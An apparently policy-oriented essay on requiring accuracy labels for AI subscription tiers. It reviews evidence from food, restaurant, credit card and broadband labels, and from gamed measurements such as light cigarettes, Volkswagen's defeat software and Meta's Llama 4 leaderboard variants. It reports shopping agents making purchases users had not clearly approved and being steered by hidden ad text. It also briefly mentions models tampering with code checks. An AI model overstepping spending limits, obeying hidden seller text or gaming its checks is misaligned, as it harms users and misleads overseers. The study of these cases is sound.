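Software agents ignore text for different reasons than people do. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and had agents based on three language models use it. In some tasks, the agents could choose among three digital subscriptions, which were, from cheapest to most expensive, Basic, Plus and Plus XL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Basic in 24 of its 30 purchases, and GPT-4o chose it in 13 of 23. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Plus XL in 20 of 27.

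The instructions included no budget or description of what the reader needed, so the differences mostly reflect the models' own tendencies. Two people who gave the same order to different agents could pay different prices. The agents could also spend money their users had not clearly agreed to spend. When Nitu and colleagues asked the agents to enter any prize draw they found, and the draw required a subscription, the agents bought the subscription in 27 of 30 attempts.

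The agents searched briefly. None found a better offer one screen down the page until the researchers asked specifically for discount codes. Claude then found it in 8 of 10 attempts, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. The agents also relied on the page's code rather than its appearance. When an advertisement was only a picture with "Order Now" drawn on it, no agent clicked it. When the researchers added a text description invisible to human visitors, the agents clicked it in 29 of 30 attempts.

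These models are now old, and newer agents may search more thoroughly. The researchers tested newspaper subscriptions, so the results can't show whether an assistant would favour its own maker's plans when shopping for AI. But the agents behaved like the GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's artificial market, which sought low prices and overlooked sellers' reasons to cheat.

An agent could therefore use an error rate that most people would skip, if the seller puts it in text near the price. The hidden description shows how a seller could abuse this by giving agents a flattering figure that no customer would see. A rule requiring machine-readable accuracy data should also require it to match the figure on the visible page.

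## What mandated labels in other markets changed

Governments already require labels on food, restaurants, loans and internet plans, so researchers can study how labels work outside experiments that pay people to read them. A label can help buyers who notice it and choose differently. Sellers may also improve a product because they have to label it, which helps every customer, including those who never read the label.

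Field trials provide good evidence that labels change buyers' choices a little, because the products normally stay the same during the trial. The evidence that labels sometimes lead sellers to improve their products a lot is weaker, because those improvements take months or years and other things change in the meantime.

### Calorie counts and trans fat

The best evidence on how labels affect buyers comes from food. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Sixteen randomised studies with 9,850 participants compared the food people chose with and without calorie labels. The labels reduced the calories chosen by 1.8 percent, from 600 to 589 for an average meal. That is less than the calories in a teaspoon of sugar, but the reviewers rated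 the evidence as high-certainty. In the eight studies that measured what people ate, calories fell by 5.9 percent, but the reviewers have little confidence in that figure because most of those studies were short and done in laboratories.

Most of the studies tested menus. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found only one trial in the Cochrane review that tested labels on packaged food in real shops (*Enforce front of pack labelling FOPL*, 2025). The menu trials are the better guide to AI plan pages, which also show the options side by side. But most diners know roughly what a calorie is, while few subscribers know what error rate to expect from a chatbot.

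Labels that judge the product may do more than labels that only give a number. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, assumes that colour-coded "traffic light" labels cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5 percent, and that warning labels cut it by 12.9 percent. These figures come from a separate meta-analysis of different products, so label design may not be the only reason they differ from the 1.8 percent figure. The modellers also assumed that the effect lasts, because they found no evidence either way.

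Labels can also lead food companies to change their products, an effect Clarke and colleagues did not assess. The usual example is trans fat, an industrial fat that raises the risk of heart disease. The United States required companies to print the amount on packaged food from January 1, 2006. Manufacturers then substantially reformulated their products to reduce or remove it, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues also found significant reductions in trans fat after labelling. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a later review of front-of-pack labels only, found such reductions only for labels that endorse healthier products.

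The label probably contributed to the change, but nobody has shown how much. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* looked for empirical studies that isolated the effect of trans-fat labels and found none. Companies also had other reasons to act, because doctors and campaigners were attacking trans fat in the same years and New York City voted in December 2006 to ban it from restaurant food. The label's own contribution may have been to set a date after which any remaining trans fat would be visible on the packet.

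If so, the label worked partly before any shopper read it, because manufacturers knew the number they would have to print and could change their recipes first. An AI company that had to publish an error rate next year could likewise improve its free model this year, which would benefit even people who never open the plan page.

The front-of-pack review suggests that companies reformulate their products more when labels are compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can label only its healthier products. The reviewers could not compare the two kinds of scheme directly. They also found studies of industry responses from only ten countries, although more than 30 have endorsed front-of-pack labels.

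### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection as a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect on January 16, 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

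Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, tested how buyers and sellers responded to the introduction of restaurant hygiene grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent.

The higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors do not control. In 1998 admissions fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the grades had cut admissions by about 20 percent. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because diners moving to better restaurants could not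 explain the whole improvement.

The Los Angeles finding became a model for disclosure policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61 percent of the debates it identified. The researchers had believed the result themselves. While planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied too much to reliably detect even a 20 percent effect, which made them ask why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

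Jin and Leslie had hospital records for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues first extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s and 1,701 confirmed cases. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the grades began. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and fell for the rest of the decade.

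Los Angeles was recovering from an outbreak that northern California had not had, so a comparison with the whole state made the recovery look like an effect of restaurant grades. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found about the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles.

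The other change was to the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had also compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. But their model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one fell and the other rose. The table shows the problem, using the rest of southern California as the comparison group. The figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17 percent.

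| | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California, actual | Rest of southern California, as the original model fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The original model uses the average of the two trends in place of each actual one. This makes foodborne illness in Los Angeles seem to have fallen by 0.14 more than elsewhere, and other disorders seem to have risen by 0.13 more. The model subtracts the second figure from the first and attributes the resulting drop of about 0.27 to the grades. With the actual trends, the same subtraction gives almost exactly zero. The error matters less when Los Angeles is compared with the whole of California. Correcting it there shrinks the estimate for compulsory grades from −0.31 to −0.20, and that estimate disappears once the list of illnesses also includes campylobacter,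 another common cause of food poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title, maintaining that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. It would also be odd for the grades to help Orange County more than Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues' re-analysis is more convincing on the health effect.

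Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so those findings stand. But without the health effect, nobody can say how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. *Fudging the nudge*, Ho's earlier study of other places, found uniform grade inflation in San Diego. A regulator that wants to know whether an accuracy label has made chatbots better should therefore measure something the label doesn't report, such as errors on a separate set of questions. Jin and Leslie tried to do this for restaurants with hospital records.

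Restaurants that could choose whether to display their grade improved almost as much as those that had to. This fits the economic theory that good sellers will disclose voluntarily once they have a standard format, which would make setting the format more important than requiring disclosure. But restaurants in cities where display was voluntary probably expected it to become mandatory soon, and Jin and Leslie warned against putting much weight on the comparison.

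Where the grade appears also matters. In San Francisco, researchers working with Yelp, the restaurant review site, put the city's existing hygiene scores on the pages where customers choose restaurants. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this lowered purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. A pop-up alert for the worst offenders lowered them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

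### Fee limits and a box on the credit card bill

In 2009 Congress passed the CARD Act, which imposed a disclosure and a set of limits on credit cards at almost the same time. From February 2010, every statement had to show how long repayment would take and how much it would cost if the customer paid only the minimum, along with the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. The Act also restricted fees. For example, a bank could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless they had explicitly agreed to the fee.

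Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, tracked 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the CARD Act did not cover and which had followed similar trends before it.

| | Fee limits | Disclosure on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour or cost | Fees fell by 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed | Customers paying at the 36-month rate rose from 5.3 to 5.7 percent |
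| Savings a year | $11.9 billion | At most about $57 million |

The fee limits saved consumers at least 200 times as much as the disclosure did. People with low credit scores saved the most, about $58 per account a year, compared with about $8 for everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money by raising interest rates or lending less, although they could not rule out a partial recovery with their data.

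The credit card bill is a somewhat unfair test of disclosure. The box appeared after customers had chosen a card and borrowed the money, and many could not afford to pay more each month. Customers who banked online often had to open a PDF of the statement to see it. The example still gives reason to doubt that a notice in a chat window can replace a rule. If a company told subscribers every time it sent their question to a cheaper model, most would probably keep using the service as before.

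An alternative is to require consent, as the limit on over-limit fees did. Banks could keep the fee but needed the customer's consent to charge it, and over-limit fees accounted for more than half of the savings among people with low credit scores. A similar rule for AI plans could let subscribers choose in advance whether to switch to a cheaper model or pause when their allowance runs out. Agarwal and colleagues explain that such limits can lower what customers pay without an equal rise in other prices, but only if competition is imperfect and customers pay little attention to the fee. The second condition seems to hold when a company switches subscribers to a cheaper model without telling them.

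### Broadband labels

The closest existing label for a tiered digital service is the one American internet providers must show for each broadband plan. Congress ordered it in 2021, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based its design on the nutrition label. Large providers had to comply by April 2024 and small ones by that October. The label shows the price, including any introductory rate, along with fees, data allowance and contract length. It also gives the plan's typical download and upload speeds and typical latency (the delay before data starts to arrive).

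The FCC left "typical" loosely defined. If a connection runs at 300 megabits a second for most of the day and at 120 in the evening, when most people are at home, one provider could call 300 typical and a more cautious one could say 120. Scott Jordan, a former chief technologist at the FCC, told the agency that the figures are not comparable between providers. New America's Open Technology Institute, a think tank, wanted providers to name the tool they use to measure latency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Group Points To A Few Early Problems With Broadband Labels*. Error rates would also be hard to compare if each AI company chose its own test questions.

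Many internet providers did not follow the FCC's rules for broadband labels. Broadband Breakfast's *Study Reveals Patchy ISP Compliance With FCC Broadband Label Requirements* (2025) reported that Jonathan Obar and Boxi Chen of York University in Toronto gave 35 providers an average score of 5.2 out of ten. Only 16 put the labels where customers choose a plan, and none earned full marks. ILSR, a group that favours locally owned networks, breaks the results down by size in *Broadband 'Nutrition Labels'*. Large providers averaged 5.8 and small ones 3.75, so a lack of staff may explain some of the failures, but it can't explain why large providers scored so low even with a template from the FCC.

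In July 2026 the FCC loosened the rules with the order *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026).

| | Original rules | After the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page | Full label beside the plan | A link or icon is enough |
| Fees that vary by location | Listed one by one | Providers may give an "up to" total, split into two parts |
| Sales by phone | Staff read the label word for word | Staff summarise the main items |
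| File that software can read | Required | Dropped |
| Labels for discontinued plans | Providers keep them for two years | Dropped |

The FCC also declined to define "typical" more closely. It argued that full labels cluttered small screens and overwhelmed shoppers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14* notes that the speed, price and contract fields all remain. But the FCC admitted that fewer people may read a label behind a link. The drop in readers could be large, because few software shoppers opened the licence agreement in the study by Bakos and colleagues. More people would presumably click on a short label about speed and price, since it is more interesting than a licence.

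The FCC dropped the data file partly because it saw no evidence that anyone had used one to build a tool for consumers, though providers had been publishing the files for less than two years. Industry groups added that outsiders could collect the same facts from the labels. The FCC also decided that Congress had asked for labels that people can read, not data that third parties can process. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* had recommended the opposite for restaurants, arguing that detailed public inspection data lets outside groups check whether a grading system works. Software agents that shop for AI models would need such a file, so a law on AI tiers would be safer if it required one explicitly.

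The archive would also matter more for AI than for broadband. The FCC reasoned that customers can rely on their contracts and bills to see what they bought. That is doubtful even for broadband, since Jordan found no measured speeds or latency on bills from five large providers. The models in a ChatGPT plan can change several times a year while the price stays the same, and without a dated record of each label, nobody could compare the plan's March label with its September label.

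Nobody seems to have measured whether the labels changed which plans people buy or made the internet faster. In the 2026 order, the FCC loosened the rules before it had evidence of their effects. It told an advisory committee to report within two years, and every four years after that, on whether people know the labels exist and use them.

### Does mandated disclosure work?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that mandated disclosure is a "spectacular failure". Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. But it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, sellers present them clearly, and buyers read, understand and use them. Buyers also face so many disclosures that each new one competes with the rest for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people would rather have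 advice than information.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued more narrowly that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make, and when sellers notice the resulting change in demand and have reason to respond. They called this "targeted transparency", and according to Ho and colleagues, their model case was the restaurant grade in Los Angeles. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the grades an "emblem of simplification", though they later questioned the 20 percent figure.

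The re-analysis therefore weakened the evidence that both camps had accepted. The remaining evidence supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider on long documents and on notices that arrive after the decision. It also suggests that the conditions Fung and colleagues described help but do not guarantee a large effect. Calorie counts on menus are simple and appear just as people choose, yet they change a meal by only 11 calories. Other report cards have had similarly modest results. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing home ratings led patients to better homes, but only slightly, and school grades affected house prices only temporarily.

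Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about readers, but a label can lead a seller to reformulate its product even if few people read it, as long as the seller dislikes the number it will have to publish. Trans fat is the best example of this, but no study separates the label's effect from everything else that was happening at the time, which weakens the case for labels. A regulator could avoid this problem by introducing an AI label in stages, with some sellers or countries starting earlier, and measuring quality among both early and late starters.

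### What the successful labels had in common

Calorie counts, restaurant grades and Yelp scores all changed choices at least a little, and all appeared where people were already choosing. People saw the credit card disclosure box only after they had chosen. For AI, the equivalent place to put a label is the plan page or the model menu.

It was also obvious what counted as better on each label. Diners know that an A is better than a B, and shoppers who had heard of trans fat wanted less of it. People can compare error rates just as easily, but not model names. Someone who reads that one Gemini plan includes Hydrogen and another includes Neon can't tell which is better. Names still help auditors and experienced users, but having to disclose a model's name gives a seller little reason to improve the product.

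Sellers would also have found it hard to invent grades or trans-fat figures, because county inspectors gave the grades and a laboratory can measure the trans fat in a biscuit. Broadband providers, by contrast, calculate their own typical speeds. An AI company that tested its own tiers would be in the same position as those providers unless a regulator could repeat the test.

Finally, sellers could afford to change the labelled feature. A manufacturer could replace an oil and a restaurant could clean its kitchen, and the 5 percent gain in revenue gave restaurants a reason to clean. An AI company can reduce errors by giving its cheap tier a better model or more thinking time, but either change costs it money on every request, so it will make one only if enough subscribers would otherwise leave.

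Even a label with all these features can backfire when a seller can choose its customers. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and others which concluded that public report cards on heart surgery reduced welfare because hospitals changed which patients they treated. An AI company could similarly lower its published error rate by having its assistant decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

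## How sellers have gamed mandated measurements

Sellers can improve a published figure without improving the product, for example by turning away difficult cases. Makers of cigarettes, cars and household appliances have found other ways, as economic theory predicts for any measure that captures only part of quality. AI developers have done much the same with benchmark scores they publish voluntarily, so a regulator that requires an accuracy figure should expect gaming from the start.

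### A smoking machine and the "light" cigarette

In March 1966 the FTC ended a ban on advertising the tar and nicotine content of cigarettes. Companies could publish the amounts if they measured them with a standard smoking machine and made no claims about health. The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. According to the National Cancer Institute, the FTC had its own laboratory ready by mid-1967.

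The FTC wanted one figure that let people compare brands, and did not expect the smoking machine to copy real smokers. Most health officials then believed that less tar meant a lower risk of lung cancer. Over the next four decades the readings fell sharply. But people who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs until they get the nicotine they need. When the agency withdrew its guidance in a Federal Register notice (2008), it considered the readings poor predictors of what a smoker inhales.

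Tiny holes in the paper around the filter also lower the readings, because they let in air that dilutes the smoke. If half of each puff is air from the holes, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who takes a 55-millilitre puff and covers the holes with a finger gets 55 millilitres of smoke, about three times as much.

*The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 24 varieties of Australian cigarette under the standard procedure and a harsher one, with 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and the filter's ventilation holes blocked. Varieties with more ventilation gave off less tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide under the standard procedure, but ventilation made no significant difference under the harsher one, which gave tar readings 268 percent higher overall.

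Manufacturers gave names such as "light" and "ultra low" to cigarettes whose machine readings fell within certain ranges. The FTC never defined or approved these names. It had barred health claims beside the readings, but the names had the same effect because many smokers took a lower-tar cigarette to be a safer one. Advertisements also credited the readings to the "FTC Method", which made them look like an official endorsement. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz said in a concurring statement that tobacco companies' own research had indicated decades earlier that lower readings did not mean less smoke, and that the companies never gave this research to the agency.

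The FTC had been asking health experts for a better test since 1994. In November 2008, with no agreement in sight, it dropped the old one. Manufacturers wanted to keep the figures and add a disclaimer, such as "results may vary". The agency refused because it thought the figures were likely to mislead people, and because its own warnings had to compete with advertisements that seemed to carry its approval. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which every company would choose its own test. AI companies now choose their own benchmarks, much as Philip Morris described, but a common test helps buyers only if it ranks products roughly as real use would.

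Removing the word "light" did not solve the problem either. Tobacco companies in Australia dropped it in 2006 under a legal settlement and switched to names such as "smooth" and "fine". Colour names also stayed in use, and Winnall and colleagues found that "gold" cigarettes still had more ventilation than "red" ones.

AI users could compensate for lower error rates by checking answers less, much as smokers compensated for lower tar ratings. Suppose a company halves its published error rate from ten in 100 answers to five. If users used to catch four of the ten errors and now catch one of the five, the errors they accept fall only from six to four. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, but a regulator could do so by giving ordinary people the old and new versions and counting the mistakes they act on. A rule on accuracy figures should also cover the names that sellers derive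 from them, because a plan called "Precise" could mislead users as "light" misled smokers.

### Cars prepared for the test

Volkswagen wrote software that detected when its diesel cars were undergoing emissions tests, using signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

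Carmakers have also created a large gap between test results and performance on the road without such software. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel rating, although the rating appeared in advertisements and on labels. The EU then announced a limit on average carbon emissions, which carmakers calculate from the same laboratory test, and many countries tied car taxes to it. If carmakers had left their model ranges unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

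Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but it averaged more than 50 percent for 2014 models, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use more than 7.5. About 65 percent of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people, which could explain some of the gap but not why it grew so sharply after 2007.

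Loose rules made much of this possible. Carmakers paid the laboratories and could submit specially prepared cars. They removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact series of speeds in the test.

The timing suggests that sellers game a figure more when fines and taxes depend on it than when it only informs buyers. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a carmaker that gamed while its rivals stayed honest gained roughly three times as much under regulation as without it. Buyers could still benefit under regulation, because gaming saved companies the cost of meeting the limit and some of that saving lowered prices. Without a limit, buyers lost, mostly because they paid more for efficiency they did not get. An AI law that required companies to disclose an error rate but set no minimum quality would resemble the case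 without a limit.

When Meta launched its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to LMArena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

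The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The released version ranked 32nd, although the scores of neighbouring models were often close. Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

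Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in January 2026.

Training on test questions, which helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, resembles tuning an engine to the test cycle. A developer can do it by accident, since public benchmarks end up in the web text that models learn from. A model can also cheat on its own, for instance by tampering with the checks on a program instead of fixing the program. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

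### An empty vacuum cleaner

Europeans used to choose vacuum cleaners largely by wattage, assuming that more power meant cleaner floors. Manufacturers responded by making increasingly powerful machines, according to the European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners*. From September 2014 the EU required a label that graded energy efficiency and cleaning performance. Laboratories measured both with an empty dust container.

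Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that the EU's energy-label test misled buyers and favoured competitors that use bags, because it ignored what happens as a machine fills with dust. The General Court of the European Union (2015) dismissed the complaint, but Dyson appealed, and in 2017 the EU's highest court sent the case back. The General Court then ruled for Dyson, as announced in its *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (2018). The law behind the label required information about energy use "during use", so the Commission had to test machines in conditions as close as possible to real ones, with the container filled to some level. The court could not separate the test from the rest of the regulation, so it annulled all of it.

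Unlike Volkswagen, the makers of bagged vacuum cleaners broke no rule. They followed the official procedure, which happened to suit their products. The judgment concerned what the law required and did not find the grades wrong. By 2023, trials with partly filled containers were giving results fairly close to the old ones. But the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) lists the replacement label as still in preparation, more than seven years after the judgment. The EU's separate limit on power stayed in force, and the average machine's power fell from about 1,800 watts around 2010 to below 1,000 in 2020.

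A buyer who wants an AI assistant to read contracts would learn little from a benchmark made of short questions. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, could take in 10 million tokens. But The Decoder reported that in a test of understanding long stories, Scout was right 15.6 percent of the time at 120,000 tokens and Maverick 28.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90.6 percent of the time.

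A seller can also make a product look better by reporting a score from a reasoning effort setting that its buyers cannot use. If OpenAI advertised the Plus plan with a score from Extra High, a setting the plan does not include, the score would misrepresent what a Plus subscriber can use, even though it would be accurate for the model.

Sellers also disclose too little about their test conditions for buyers to make the correction themselves. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at a week in September when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. On the published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at long programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie thought the truth was more complicated, because the companies disclosed very little about the prompts, tools and methods behind the scores. Even a marking rule can affect scores.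 When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's only from 49 to 50.

### Cut-offs and self-declared figures

Cut-offs give sellers a reason to make small improvements that move a product just past them. In the United States, a carmaker owes a tax of $1,000 on a car rated just under 22.5 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5 or more. The economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that carmakers adjust their ratings to land just on the favourable side of such cut-offs. Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 avoids the tax but saves its driver almost no fuel. The company gets no tax reduction for improving a car from 18.0 to 18.4, which would save more.

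A label that graded AI plans from A to G would create the same incentive. If an A required fewer than five faulty answers in 100, a company would have good reason to cut one plan's rate from 5.2 to 4.9 but little reason to cut another's from 9 to 7. Grades can also stop distinguishing products. EU rules require label designers to set class A at a level they expect most models to take at least ten years to reach. About 90 percent of registered washing machine models reached it within six years. Some of that is probably real progress, but shoppers can no longer learn much from an A. A plain number avoids both problems, though fewer people may understand it at a glance.

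A seller doesn't need to tune its product if nobody checks what it declares. Since December 2020 Apple has required app developers to state what data each app collects in a privacy label on its App Store. Apple does not verify the labels before it displays them. In January 2021 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, checked about two dozen apps and found that more than a dozen had misleading or inaccurate labels. One game had the best possible label, "Data Not Collected", but sent Facebook and Google information that could identify his phone. Some developers may not have known what the advertising code in their apps was doing. This was a small check in the scheme's first weeks, but it shows that labels can be unreliable when sellers write them and nobody verifies them.

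Most EU energy labels also rest on the manufacturer's own declaration. In a recent joint project, national authorities sent 265 products to laboratories, and 43 percent missed their declared energy performance by more than the rules allow. The authorities had picked products they suspected, so the rate for the whole market is probably lower.

An AI company can mislead by publishing only the best of several accurate scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million LMArena comparisons and found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased variants and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

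Choosing the best of many scores raises a result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose ten identical models are scored with a typical random error of 15 points. The best score will average about 23 points above their true level, and the best of 27 about 30 points above. Real variants also differ in quality, and in Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing ten of them raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Part of that gain is legitimate if the company releases the winning variant, but LMArena did not guarantee that the version on its ranking matched the one on sale.

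Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking and had complained that its own model was shown too rarely. Their main findings rest on records of which models LMArena showed and how often, so this conflict of interest matters less than it would if the findings depended on judgment.

### Secret tests, samples bought in shops, tolerances and fines

Keeping a test secret prevents sellers from training on its questions, and changing the questions regularly limits the damage when some leak. Secrecy is harder to keep for AI than for cars, because a tester has to send the questions to the seller's own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena. In their experiment, raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a related test from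 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A regulator should therefore use each question once and then publish it. Its accounts should also behave like ordinary ones, because hundreds of exam questions from a new subscriber in one afternoon would be as easy for a seller to detect as a car on a test stand.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's deception by testing its cars as people drive them. Since 2017 the EU has required on-road tests for pollutants, and it has replaced the old laboratory test for fuel use with a stricter one. Monitoring of cars registered in 2021 found that petrol and diesel models used about 20 percent more fuel than their new ratings, a much smaller gap than Reynaert and Sallee had measured for 2014 models. LMArena made a similar correction when it added the downloadable version of Maverick to its ranking. The equivalent for a ChatGPT or Claude plan is to buy the plan and test it with the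 default settings.

To allow for measurement error, inspectors fail a product only if it tests worse than the declared figure by more than a set margin, called the tolerance band. Manufacturers soon learned to declare figures better than their own test results by up to that margin, and in 2016 the EU made clear that only inspectors may use it.

The same temptation would arise with error rates. Suppose a company's assistant gives 4 faulty answers in 100, but the company declares 3. If a regulator asks 1,000 questions and, to allow for chance, fails the company only when more than 4.06 percent of the answers are wrong, it would catch the company a little under half the time. With 4,000 questions, the limit falls to about 3.5 percent, and the regulator would catch the company about 93 percent of the time. In both cases an honest company would fail roughly one test in 40. A regulator that can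 afford only small tests should expect sellers to understate their error rates.

Penalties matter little if inspections are rare. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back cars. EU countries, however, had recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections of energy-labelled products by the end of 2025, while the product database lists around two million models. A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. The Commission has opened proceedings against Portugal and Romania for reporting no in-depth checks in 2023.

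Meta's penalty over Llama 4 was mainly damage to its reputation. When the company launched Muse Spark a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the earlier manipulation and wrote that the new scores still had to hold up in independent tests. The risk of such coverage may deter a company whose launches attract reporters, but it will not deter an obscure reseller.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a company can test at once, for example at three. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would include checks for leaked questions, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaned-up set of questions. Both ideas would suit a mandatory label, because a regulator could require sellers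 to register each test before running it and to report every result. A company could still run unregistered trials on a private copy of the test, which is another reason to keep the questions secret.

Even a good test goes out of date, so the law has to let someone replace it. The FTC spent fourteen years looking for a better cigarette test while the old figures stayed in the advertisements. The vacuum-cleaner label disappeared because its test was part of the regulation. A law on AI tiers could avoid both outcomes by requiring companies to report an error rate and letting an agency set the test questions and change them every few months.

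## Disclosure duties already imposed on AI products

Two American disclosure duties, both concerning hospitals, have come close to requiring an error rate for an AI product. Texas imposed one on a single company after accusing it of advertising a false figure. A federal health agency imposed the other on a class of software and will end it on December 28, 2026. Other laws cover hiring tools and the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but they deal more with bias, training data and safety than with accuracy.

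### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

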